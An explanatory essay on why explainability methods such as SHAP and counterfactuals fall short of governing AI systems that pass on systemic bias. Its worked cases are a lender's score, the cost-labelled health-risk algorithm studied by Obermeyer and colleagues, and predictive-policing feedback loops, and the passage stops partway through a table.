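# The limits of explainability in governing AI and systemic bias

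## What explaining an AI system means, and what governing one requires

Explainability is the degree to which people can get a true and understandable account of why an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced an output. The term often also covers interpretability, which means that a person can read a system's workings directly. Governments and international bodies have put explainability near the centre of AI policy. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) cites a 2019 count in which 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents referred to transparency or explainability. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised in 2024) calls for plain information, where feasible, about the factors behind a decision, so that the people affected can understand the output. It also calls for information that lets people challenge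 an output that harms them.

Much of this policy assumes that people who understand a system can control it, but understanding and control are separate. Control, or governability, is the capacity of accountable institutions to decide what a system is for, detect when it goes wrong, correct or stop it, and repair the harm. The difference matters most for systemic bias, a lasting disadvantage for a group that comes from how institutions and social conditions work together, whether or not anyone intends it. Its causes may lie well outside the AI system that passes it on.

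### Models, features and labels

A trained model is a calculation whose numbers a computer has fitted to past examples. Suppose a lender has records of each past borrower's income, missed payments and years at the current address, and of whether they repaid. Facts such as income are called features, and the outcome the model learns to predict, here repayment, is called the label. During training, the computer adjusts the weight on each feature until the model's predictions come close to the recorded outcomes. The lender then applies the same weights to new applicants.

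Features and labels are often proxies, measured quantities that stand in for something else. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, give several examples, including arrests as a proxy for crime and a student's grade average as a proxy for success at college. Random errors in a proxy do limited damage because they average out with enough data. A proxy does more damage when it tracks the real quantity differently in different groups. If managers watch one group of factory workers more closely than another, they will record more mistakes in that group, which may then seem to justify watching that group even more closely.

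Suresh and Guttag use a hypothetical example of two engineers to show why it matters where a bias enters a system. One engineer finds that her smile detector fails more often on women, so she collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague finds that his model for rating job candidates underrates women. He also collects more records of women, but nothing changes, because the model was trained to predict scores given by human assessors and the new scores carried the same prejudice as the old ones.

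Choosing the label a model will predict also sets the model's aim. Barocas and Selbst (2015) made this point to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*. Before training a model to find "good" employees, an employer must define "good" in measurable terms. Reasonable people will disagree about the definition, and each definition may favour or burden different groups.

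Features raise a harder problem, because a proxy can do harm by being accurate. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company that built a tool to predict which employees would soon quit. The distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Evolv dropped it because it knew that residential segregation ties distance to race, but other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how strong such a correlation must be to cause concern, or how useful a feature must be to justify keeping it.

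Perfect data would not remove the difficulty. Suresh and Guttag use "historical bias" to describe cases where a model reflects the world accurately but the world itself is the problem. In 2018, women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives. More data cannot settle whether an image search for "CEO" should reproduce that share, because that is a question about values. Harm can also arise after the model is finished. Courts have used scores built to predict future crime to help set sentence lengths, which is a different task, and inspecting the model would not reveal this change in use.

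### Ways of explaining a model

The most direct route is to build a model that people can read. Its designers restrict its form, for instance to a few if-then rules or a short weighted sum, so that a person can follow the whole calculation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the best-known advocate of this approach, disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin reports that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features. A three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts that takes more than 130 inputs.

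Many organisations instead keep a complex or secret model, a "black box", and add explanations afterwards. Feature attribution divides one output among the inputs, with a figure for how much each raised or lowered it. LIME, an early method, fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour in the neighbourhood of a single case. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows from game theory a rule for sharing a joint payoff among players. It starts from the model's average prediction and asks how the expected prediction changes as each feature's value becomes known. In complex models the answer depends on the order in which the features come in, so SHAP averages over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the output meets three conditions together:

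- the contributions add up to the actual output;
- a missing feature gets zero;
- a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature matters at least as much as before.

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change in a person's data that would have changed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant whom a lender refused at an income of £30,000 but would have accepted at £45,000. Such an explanation discloses nothing about the model's internal logic, which makes it attractive to companies with trade secrets. Several counterfactuals can be true at once, and which change is "smallest" depends on how one compares, say, a rise in pay with a change of job. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering people a varied set of counterfactuals.

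Rudin objects to explaining black boxes with a second, simpler model. If the simple model matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. So it must differ somewhere, and an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. It can also match the original's outputs while misdescribing how the original produced them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the American data, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions using race. A defendant would then read that race was the reason, although the original never used it. Rudin would call the second model a summary of predictions. That seems right, though such a summary can still help someone check whether a system treats groups differently. The objection mostly doesn't apply to counterfactuals, since anyone with access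 to the model can rerun it to check them, but they cover little of the model.

A third approach studies the internals of neural networks, which have millions or more fitted numbers, and tries to work out what particular parts do. Language models, which write out reasons of their own, bring further difficulties. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) caution in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that, whatever the method, an accurate account of how a model behaves may not enable anyone to change that behaviour. Engineers can relabel data, retrain the model or filter its outputs, but none of these is guaranteed to stop the unwanted behaviour.

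### A lender's score, explained completely

A small example shows how much an explanation can deliver when everything goes well. A lender scores applicants with this formula, where income is in units of €10,000:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments + 1 × years at current address

The lender approves anyone who scores 8 or more. One applicant earns €30,000, has missed no payments and has lived at the current address for one year. The score is 6 − 0 + 1 = 7, so the lender refuses. The average applicant earns €40,000, has missed one payment and has lived at the current address for five years, which gives a score of 8 − 3 + 5 = 10.

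For a weighted sum like this one, if the features vary independently, a feature's SHAP contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

| Feature | Weight | Applicant | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€10,000s) | 2 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Missed payments | −3 | 0 | 1 | +3 |
| Years at current address | 1 | 1 | 5 | −4 |

The contributions sum to −3, which takes the average score of 10 down to the applicant's 7. The short address history lowered the score the most. In the counterfactuals, the applicant would be approved with either one more year at the address or €5,000 more income.

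The contributions depend on the comparison group as well as on the model. If the average applicant had lived at their address for two years instead of five, the average score would be 7 and the address would account for −1 instead of −4, even though the formula, the applicant and the refusal would be the same.

Still, this explanation is complete by any ordinary standard. The applicant can see the formula, check the sum, find a wrong entry and learn what would change the result. But the applicant cannot learn from it whether years at an address should count at all. Someone who moved to the country last year cannot have five years at an address there, however reliable they are with money, so the feature is partly a proxy for migration. The applicant also cannot learn why some groups move house more often than others. That would take a structural explanation, which refers to the social arrangement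 in which the outcome occurs. Rudin similarly notes that "explanation" in this field means understanding how a model works, as opposed to how the world works.

### What policymakers hope to get

Jessica Newman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the hopes of engineers, users and policymakers for explainability in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*. Newman took four policy aims from *Explainable AI* (2019), a briefing by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Explanations should give users confidence that a system works, guard against bias, help organisations comply with rules, and give individuals some agency in decisions about them. The last aim covers both challenging a decision and adapting to it. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, stresses challenging decisions, noting that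 people who know the reasons for a decision can judge whether the reasoning was flawed. Lawyers have long disputed how far European data-protection law gives people a right to such reasons.

Engineers also want explanations to help them find errors. Newman cites a 2020 study of 20 organisations, with about 30 interviews, in which most deployments of explanation methods served the organisations' own engineers, who used them as "sanity checks" and to catch spurious correlations. Few explanations reached the people affected by the decisions. Organisations cited privacy risks and the difficulty of producing good explanations in real time, but in Newman's reading the biggest obstacle was that they had no clear idea what the explanations were for. The study is several years old and too small to establish how common this is, but it shows that an organisation can make serious use of explainability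 and still leave outsiders no better informed.

*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* examines five cases in American and European policy from the lawmaker's perspective. It concludes that explainability methods from machine-learning research are often too complex for understaffed regulators to evaluate, too uncertain to support a clear test of compliance, and too narrow, since they explain only a small part of a larger system. Policymakers find broad disclosure much easier to require.

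The survey describes a case from Idaho, where a state legislator introduced a bill in 2019 on pretrial risk assessment tools, which estimate whether an accused person will reoffend or fail to appear in court. The bill would have opened the tools to public inspection and banned any tool that was not "free from bias". A computer science professor told legislators that definitions of fairness conflict, and another witness asked who would assess the tools and who would pay. The legislature dropped the ban, kept the disclosure rules and passed the bill almost unanimously, partly because legislators could support transparency without agreeing that there was a problem. The law is strong for a disclosure law, since developers must open all documents and data used to build a tool and may not claim trade secrecy. But it leaves defence lawyers, researchers and watchdog groups to find and fix problems.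 Three and a half years later, the survey found the law's effects hard to assess, and the Idaho groups it consulted were doing no ongoing work on these tools.

### The four capacities of governability

Some official principles treat governing a system as distinct from explaining it. NATO's AI strategy lists explainability and governability as separate commitments. Under governability, NATO asks that military systems keep to their intended functions, that people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that they can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. In 2024 the OECD added a similar demand for mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. Both passages concern the machine itself. Civil uses also need a fourth capacity, redress, because a welfare office or lender that switches off a faulty system still owes something to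 the people it wrongly refused.

The first step in governing a system is deciding what it is for, and explanations of its outputs help least with this step. Newman recalls the students in England who discovered that a simple algorithm had set their exam results partly by their schools' past performance, which gave richer schools an advantage. They understood the method well enough, and protested in cities around the country because they rejected it. An institution that can set aims would have debated whether the method was acceptable before using it.

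Detecting failure usually takes measurement across many people. The lender's table is accurate for one applicant, but a thousand such tables would reveal a pattern only if somebody collected them and compared groups. The measurement can also be faulty. Suresh and Guttag report that dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two standard test sets for facial analysis. A commercial product could therefore fail badly on these women with little effect on its overall score.

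Correcting an AI system takes authority as well as knowledge. The guiding principle of the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on models in banks is "effective challenge". According to the survey of policy uses, this means the bank's critics should be independent of the people who built the model, technically able, and influential enough to force a change. They also need to know something about the world outside the model. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) gives the example of a credit score that underrates a minority group. Simply raising the group's scores could steer loans to members who cannot repay them, and the defaults would then burden the same community.

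Repair generally comes through appeals, compensation and liability. A person who sues must normally show that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the harm. Explanations can help with both, but according to the survey they rarely prove the causal link conclusively. In 2022 the European Commission proposed easing that burden by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence and, in some cases, presume the link. Disclosure without a remedy can leave a person no better off. In the Loomis case, which concerned a COMPAS score, Wisconsin's supreme court held that the tool's opacity and possible racial bias did not violate due process, though it required a written notice of the tool's limitations in such cases.

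### The case for explainability

Explanation is still necessary. A person can hardly contest a decision without knowing what it was based on, and a readable system would immediately expose some of the most damaging faults. COMPAS scores leave out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are meant to weigh separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, and points out that they could see it if the model were open. The COMPAS form has more than 130 entries, so with a 1% rate of typing errors, over half of all forms would contain a mistake, and a defendant who sees only the score has no way to find it.

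Making a model readable can also help people improve it. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy records that went back to the 1890s. Swapping one algorithm for another changed performance by at most 1%, while being able to interpret the results, correct the data and discard false assumptions improved it significantly. Having to explain decisions can also deter lenders from discriminating, as the US Senate reasoned when it discussed credit law in 1976. A lender that must print "years at current address" on a refusal letter has some reason to check whether its model should use that feature.

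Kroll makes the most ambitious argument, that policy should never accept that a system is inscrutable by nature. People design software for a purpose, and whoever deploys it has judged it fit for that purpose, so there are always reasons that others can demand and examine. Outsiders can study the design: its goals, the alternatives its makers rejected, and the tests it passed. They can also study its behaviour by measuring inputs, outputs and outcomes. When a company says that nobody can understand its system, Kroll argues that it is either refusing to share what it knows or has failed to find out, and proposes treating a failure to find out as malpractice. The argument holds even for very complex models because it doesn't depend on tracing each calculation.

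Kroll nonetheless rejects an individual right to explanation as the remedy for opacity. Such a right misses group-level effects such as discrimination, and it neither gives people a real understanding of their own cases nor changes the balance of power between them and the system's operator. Policies should instead make organisations record and disclose their assumptions, their choices and their grounds for thinking the system adequate, and then test the system in practice. In one of Kroll's examples, which is close to the lender's formula, a model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay more often. Good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, so a proper review would reject the feature even if the correlation were strong. Years at an address would have to pass the same review. Before scoring any applicants, the lender would need to show why stable residence bears on repayment, how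 the model performed without that feature, and how refusals fall across groups.

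## A health-risk score that mistook low spending for good health

In a well-known case from American health care, the fault was in the label, whereas the doubtful part of the lender's formula was a feature. Developers wanted a score that would identify the patients with the greatest health needs, but they trained the model to predict which patients would cost the most.

Many American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes that give people with complex health needs dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk scores to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They did not name the product, but PBS's *Racially-biased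 medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified it as Impact Pro, made by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

### Equal scores, unequal health

The researchers had the 2013 to 2015 records of primary-care patients at a large academic hospital, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. All had insurance, mostly commercial. Each year the model scored every patient on the age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs in the previous year's insurance claims. It did not use race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

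Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. If the score measured need, the two groups would have been about equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Clinical measurements also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. Earlier research on diabetes suggests that the difference in blood sugar alone would mean a difference of about 30% in death rates.

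The researchers ran a simulation to find out how many places the bias affected. They took a White patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients actually had, which a model can only predict, so 46.5% is better read as a measure of the gap than as a target. None of the models the researchers later trained came near it.

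### How an accurate prediction of cost misjudged need

The label was a patient's total medical spending in the following year. Judged against that label, the score treated the two groups about equally. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Statisticians call such a score calibrated, because the same score goes with the same average outcome in both groups:

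average cost at a given score, Black patients ≈ average cost at that score, White patients

The score passed a fairness test when the outcome was cost but failed the same test when the outcome was illness. Some fairness tests conflict with each other, but this disagreement came from the choice of outcome. An auditor who checked only whether the model predicted cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have approved it.

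The two results can both be true because less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the gap was $1,144, so differences in the type of illness explain only about a third of the $1,801 gap. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

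As an illustration, if each chronic condition added $1,800 to a patient's yearly costs, a Black patient who costs $1,801 less than an equally ill White patient would need about one more condition to get the same score. Making the model better at predicting cost would not close this gap, because its scores would then match the difference in spending more closely.

Lack of insurance cannot explain why Black patients at this hospital cost less than equally ill White patients, because everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to two groups of causes in earlier research. Poverty keeps insured people from getting care when they live far from a clinic, lack transport, or cannot leave a job or children. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination or the relationship between doctor and patient. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a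 Black or a White doctor, and those with a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care. Other studies found that Black patients trust the health system less and that doctors misjudge their tolerance of pain. The 2019 study did not measure how much each cause contributed at this hospital.

### Training the same model on a different label

Cost was an understandable choice because the programme was partly meant to save money and sick people tend to cost more. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer, an emergency physician and health researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said that cost is an efficient summary of a person's needs, appears in many data sets and requires no cleaning. Hospitals, universities and government agencies used similar scores. When the Society of Actuaries compared the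 ten most widely used products, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

Other labels were available, however. Care-management programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase some spending, such as on primary care. This suggests predicting either illness itself or only the avoidable costs, which are those of emergency visits and hospital stays. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on two-thirds of their data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

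| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the high-risk group. The new model was worse at predicting total cost, but the patients it ranked highest accounted for almost as much avoidable cost, 18.2% against 18.7%. Even a hospital that cared only about preventing expensive emergencies would therefore have lost very little by switching. Both labels are defensible and both models look competent by ordinary standards, so a developer could easily choose between them for convenience.

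Doctors had a chance to correct the score, since the hospital asked them about everyone above the 55th percentile, but they left most of the bias in place. Of the people enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, at the rates it actually used, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. If it had enrolled those with the most predicted illness within each band, the figure would have been 26.9%. Doctors did not fully control these outcomes, because eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected enrolment.

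When WIRED asked whether the score in the study was its product, Optum replied that doctors should never treat these tools as a substitute for their own expertise. This common defence is sensible advice, but doctors' expertise made little difference at this hospital. Doctors would not necessarily do better without a score, either. In a news report kept by the AI Incident Database (2019), the computer scientist Rayid Ghani described unpublished comparisons in public health, criminal justice and education in which his team found machine-learning systems biased, but less so than people.

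### What a feature attribution would have shown

A patient with five chronic conditions might score just below the threshold. A feature attribution, which divides the score among the inputs, might show that the diagnoses raised it and that low spending in the previous year lowered it. In *Beyond Model Interpretability*, Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) expect such an explanation to highlight past cost. The explanation would be true and its contributions would add up, but race would not appear because the model never received it. A counterfactual explanation would be stranger still: the patient would have qualified after spending more on health care.

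Neither explanation would have exposed the fault, because an attribution covers only the inputs and the fault was in the label. A developer who saw past spending ranked as the top input might delete it, but the model would still predict future spending, now from procedures, medications and type of insurance. The developers eventually fixed the fault by keeping the inputs and replacing the label.

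An attribution for one patient, like the lender's table, cannot show a pattern across groups. Anyone with the health records needed to compare thousands of attributions by race and illness could instead compare the scores directly, as the researchers did.

The patient would also not learn why the spending was low. They might be healthy, or they might go without care because the clinic is a two-hour bus ride away. The model's calculation is the same in both cases, so one can tell them apart only by knowing the patient's circumstances.

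### Structural explanation

Smart and Kasirzadeh, both researchers at Google, argue that some questions about a model's outputs require an account of the society around it. They start with an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's 1981 book *Forms of Explanation*. A teacher decides in advance that a class of 50 will receive one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. One explanation is that she wrote an original and thoughtful final paper. Garfinkel thinks this is inadequate, because several students could have written such papers but only one could have got an A. Mary got it because her paper was the best in the class and the teacher had allowed for only one A. Inspecting her paper would not reveal that grading rule.

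The hospital's programme also graded on a curve. It automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile, about three in a hundred, no matter how many patients were ill or how sick they were. A full explanation of why a patient missed out therefore has to include how many places the hospital chose to fill automatically and how the score ranked everyone else.

Social structures are larger and last longer than a grading curve, which is one rule that one person can change. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young described them as institutional rules, everyday routines of interaction, the distribution of resources, and physical things such as buildings and roads, all acting in combination. People act within these conditions, which open some options and close others. The spending gap fits this description well, and it can arise without anyone intending it. Insurance contracts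 are rules, the way doctors talk to patients is a routine, money and appointments are resources, and the distance to a clinic is physical.

Sally Haslanger, another philosopher, contrasts structural explanations with two rivals. Some people attribute women's continued economic disadvantage to biology, claiming that women are less capable than men. Others attribute it to individual choice, saying that women more often put children ahead of careers. A structural explanation refers to women's positions in an economy whose institutions and norms make some choices much more disadvantageous for them than for men. It is compatible with women making those choices, but it also addresses why they face those options. The same three kinds of explanation could apply to the hospital's figures. Black patients might cost less because they are healthier, but the clinical measurements rule this out at any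 given score. They might choose to seek less care. Or they might face obstacles and treatment that make seeking care harder and less worthwhile.

Smart and Kasirzadeh give the third answer. In their account, the score discriminated because developers built it for a health system with long-standing racial inequities and used that system's spending as a measure of need. Black patients' lower costs reflected exclusion, poor access and underinvestment in their communities, and the score then directed extra care away from them. This explains why the error disadvantaged Black patients in particular. The label alone does not explain that, because predicting cost instead of need could in principle have favoured any group. Obermeyer has since argued that predicting cost also works against poorer, rural and less-educated patients, and others who get less care than they need.

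The account has weaknesses as an explanation of this one hospital. It relies on evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues had already gathered, and it lists several historical causes without estimating how much any of them contributed. Smart and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that rigorous structural explanations require considerable sociological expertise and are not useful in every situation.

### Why a structural explanation does not choose the remedy

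If the structural account is right, a hospital could respond by paying for transport, opening clinics in the evening, hiring more Black doctors or changing how its staff treat pain. A legislature could change the rules on insurance. "Unequal access to care" is a reason for all of these, but it does not show which should come first. Every patient in the 2019 sample already had insurance, so extending coverage would not have narrowed the gap measured there, although it might matter a great deal elsewhere.

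One way forward is to estimate how much each cause contributes. Ou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts*, did so with national survey data on 20,789 American adults in 2009 and 19,508 in 2016. They compared average spending between two racial groups among people alike in age, sex, region, marital status and family poverty. If x stands for one combination of these characteristics, the total gap is

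gap = sum over all x of (share of people with x) × (average spending at x in the better-off group − average spending at x in the worse-off group)

They then estimated how much each of four factors contributed to the spending gap by calculating how much average spending in the worse-off group would change if that factor were distributed as it is in the better-off group. The factors were insurance; income, education and employment together; health behaviours such as smoking; and health status. They also estimated the gap that would remain if the groups matched on all four.

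Socioeconomic status and health status contributed most to the gap. Insurance also mattered, particularly for Hispanic people, and health behaviours contributed very little. Some of the gap remained unexplained, especially in comparisons with White people, and Ou and colleagues suspect that unmeasured or structural causes account for it. They suggest that a large contribution from insurance would support wider public coverage, and one from socioeconomic status would support improving education or economic opportunity. These figures cannot be applied directly to the hospital, because the survey included uninsured people and treated health as one of the causes, whereas the $1,801 gap compares people who are equally ill.

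Even exact figures would not settle which intervention to choose. The largest cause may be the most expensive or the slowest to change. Authority also matters, since a hospital can pay for taxis but cannot rewrite insurance law. A measure that works for one group may do little for another. People have to decide which gap they most want to close, whose money to use, and what they would give up for it. Smart and Kasirzadeh also say that the right intervention depends on the context and on what one wants to change.

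The developer, meanwhile, could replace the label without settling any of this. A new label gets more of the people who face those obstacles into a programme that offers them nurses and appointments. This helps them much sooner than removing the obstacles would, though it does not bring a clinic closer or make a doctor more trustworthy.

### What openness contributed

Transparency was still useful in this case. The researchers found the fault because they could see the model's inputs, scores and label, and what later happened to the patients. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that such access is rare. Outsiders who study a proprietary system can often document a disparity, but without the training data and the label they can only guess at what caused it and how to fix it.

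The researchers did not, however, need to trace how the model combined its inputs. *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer's (2024) written testimony to the US Senate, bases a policy proposal on this. Under it, developers would have to state exactly what their product predicts, so that nobody could sell a cost prediction as a measure of "health risk" or "health needs". Evaluators would then test the predictions on independent data, overall and for legally protected groups. Neither step requires examining the model's inner workings or revealing trade secrets. Obermeyer compares this to drug regulation, in which a company names the outcome its drug should improve and a trial measures the effect. He co-founded a company that offers such evaluations free of charge, so he has an interest in the proposal, but the 2019 study is good evidence that the method works.

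Testing seems the more important of the two steps. The Society of Actuaries openly graded these products on how well they predicted cost, so many specialists must have known that the label was cost. The bias came to light when somebody compared the scores with patients' health.

### What the manufacturer changed, and what came after

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

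The company was less forthcoming in public. According to Government Technology, UnitedHealth Group said the researchers had confirmed that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was accurate, but the problem was that the model was designed to predict cost rather than health. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* reported that New York regulators began looking into the product within days of the study's publication.

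More than four years later, nobody outside the company seemed to know how far the repair had gone. The Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026) records a February 2024 hearing at which Obermeyer said he had worked unpaid with the company's engineers to rebuild the score, but that it was unclear whether the company was selling the new version or the old one. None of the companies with such products had publicly disavowed them, and he believed that cost-based scores were still in use. He was well informed but gave no count of current products, which would have been hard for anyone to produce. The committee's chairman, Ron Wyden, complained that the federal health department did not really oversee such systems. No public body could confirm that patients were getting the tested correction.

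Other risk scores may not have the same fault. The actuarial firm Milliman (2020) applied the 2019 study's definition of bias to two of its own models for Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, and found no sign of racial bias. The result deserves some caution because Milliman was testing its own products, but it is still a reason to test each score separately instead of assuming that all of them fail.

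Later research supports the view that the label was the problem. A 2025 study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, used a measure called AEq to compare how well a model can learn from different groups' data. Among patients rated high-risk by a model that used total cost as the label, Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on this measure. When the label was chronic conditions instead, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Developers could use this check to compare labels before releasing a product. Among lower-risk patients, however, differences between racial groups remained with every label.

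Need may be the wrong target too. The programmes assume that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra care. Also in 2025, *New healthcare payment models* examined the risk score that Medicare uses to adjust payments. The score worked well on average, but at every level of risk most patients had no hospital stay and a small minority accounted for most of the stays. Such a score can help set fair payments but still be a poor guide to which individuals would benefit from help.

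Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, tested a different way to prioritise patients for care management in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. They report that Medicaid care management still typically relies on scores that predict future cost or hospital use. Such a score may put a comatose patient near the top of the list, though a care coordinator can do little for that patient, while someone who has just started insulin may rank much lower. The study followed 9,266 high-risk adults in Washington State. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by their predicted risk of emergency visits and hospital stays, while the other switched to ranking them by how much the programme would reduce that risk. The switch led to 92 fewer visits per 1,000 member-months, with similar effects across racial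 groups.

The clinics were not assigned at random, and several of the researchers work for Waymark, which ran the programme and earns money when hospital use falls, so the size of the effect needs confirmation. Predicted benefit is closer to the purpose of a care programme than either cost or illness. But Sheth and colleagues still had to choose a measure of benefit, and they chose visits to emergency departments and hospitals.

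## Predictive policing and data that record where police looked

The developers of the hospital score could replace a bad label because good records of illness already existed. Police departments cannot do the same because no full record of crime exists. They know about the incidents that residents report and those that officers find, and officers find more where they patrol more.

Predictive policing software uses these records to forecast crime. Some systems rate people, such as the one behind the Chicago police's "heat list" of about 400 residents. Others rate locations so that officers can patrol them before a crime happens. The best-known place-based system was PredPol, which professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed and released in 2011.

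### A forecast with nothing hidden

PredPol's founders published their method, which few of their competitors did. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, adapted a formula that seismologists use for earthquake aftershocks. Burglars often return to the same area, so each crime temporarily raises the forecast for the place where it happened. The software divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet and calculates a rate for each:

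crimes expected per day in a box = background rate + sum over past incidents in the box of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the incident)

Here θ is the average number of further crimes that each incident sets off, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. With a background rate of 0.02, θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1, a burglary immediately raises the rate to 0.05, and after a week the rate falls to about 0.035. Each day the software lists the boxes with the highest rates for officers to visit.

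PredPol's formula uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. The company argued that leaving out race and personal details removed the risk of civil rights violations. The formula is also about as explainable as a forecast can be, because anyone with the records could trace a box's rank to particular incidents.

The trouble is in what the records measure:

recorded crime = actual crime × chance that a crime gets recorded

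The chance that police record a crime depends on the type of crime, on whether residents trust the police enough to call them, and on how often officers pass by. In a 2019 federal survey in the United States, only 41% of victims of violent crime said they had told the police. Drug possession usually has no victim to report it, so records of it mostly reflect where officers searched. *To predict and serve?* (2016), by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, concluded that predictive policing software "is predicting future policing, not future crime".

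### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac tested this with drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics with a 2011 national health survey. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly uniform across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside the clusters.

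Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published formula on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each part of the city. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of White residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the White rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups. In a second run, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added those crimes to the records. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted areas grew steadily.

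PredPol replied that it did not use drug offences or arrests in its forecasts. This is a serious objection, and it means the study shows what the formula does with drug records, not what PredPol did in any city. Critics also pointed out that the survey estimated drug use by where people live, though they may buy or use drugs elsewhere. According to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The group adds that the feedback does not depend on the estimates, because even if the first records were representative, extra discoveries in targeted areas would soon make them unrepresentative.

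### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains why this happens by reducing the process to an urn model, a standard device in probability theory. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day the department draws a ball at random, sends its one patrol to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

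Suppose the two districts have equal crime, but A starts with two records and B with one, perhaps because an officer happened to be in A when a crime occurred. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every patrol finds a crime. (If only one in ten did, the counts would grow in the same way, but ten times more slowly.) The first patrol goes to A with probability 2/3. If it does, the count becomes 3 to 1, and the next patrol goes to A with probability 3/4.

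| Patrols so far | Possible records in A and B, with their probabilities |
|---|---|
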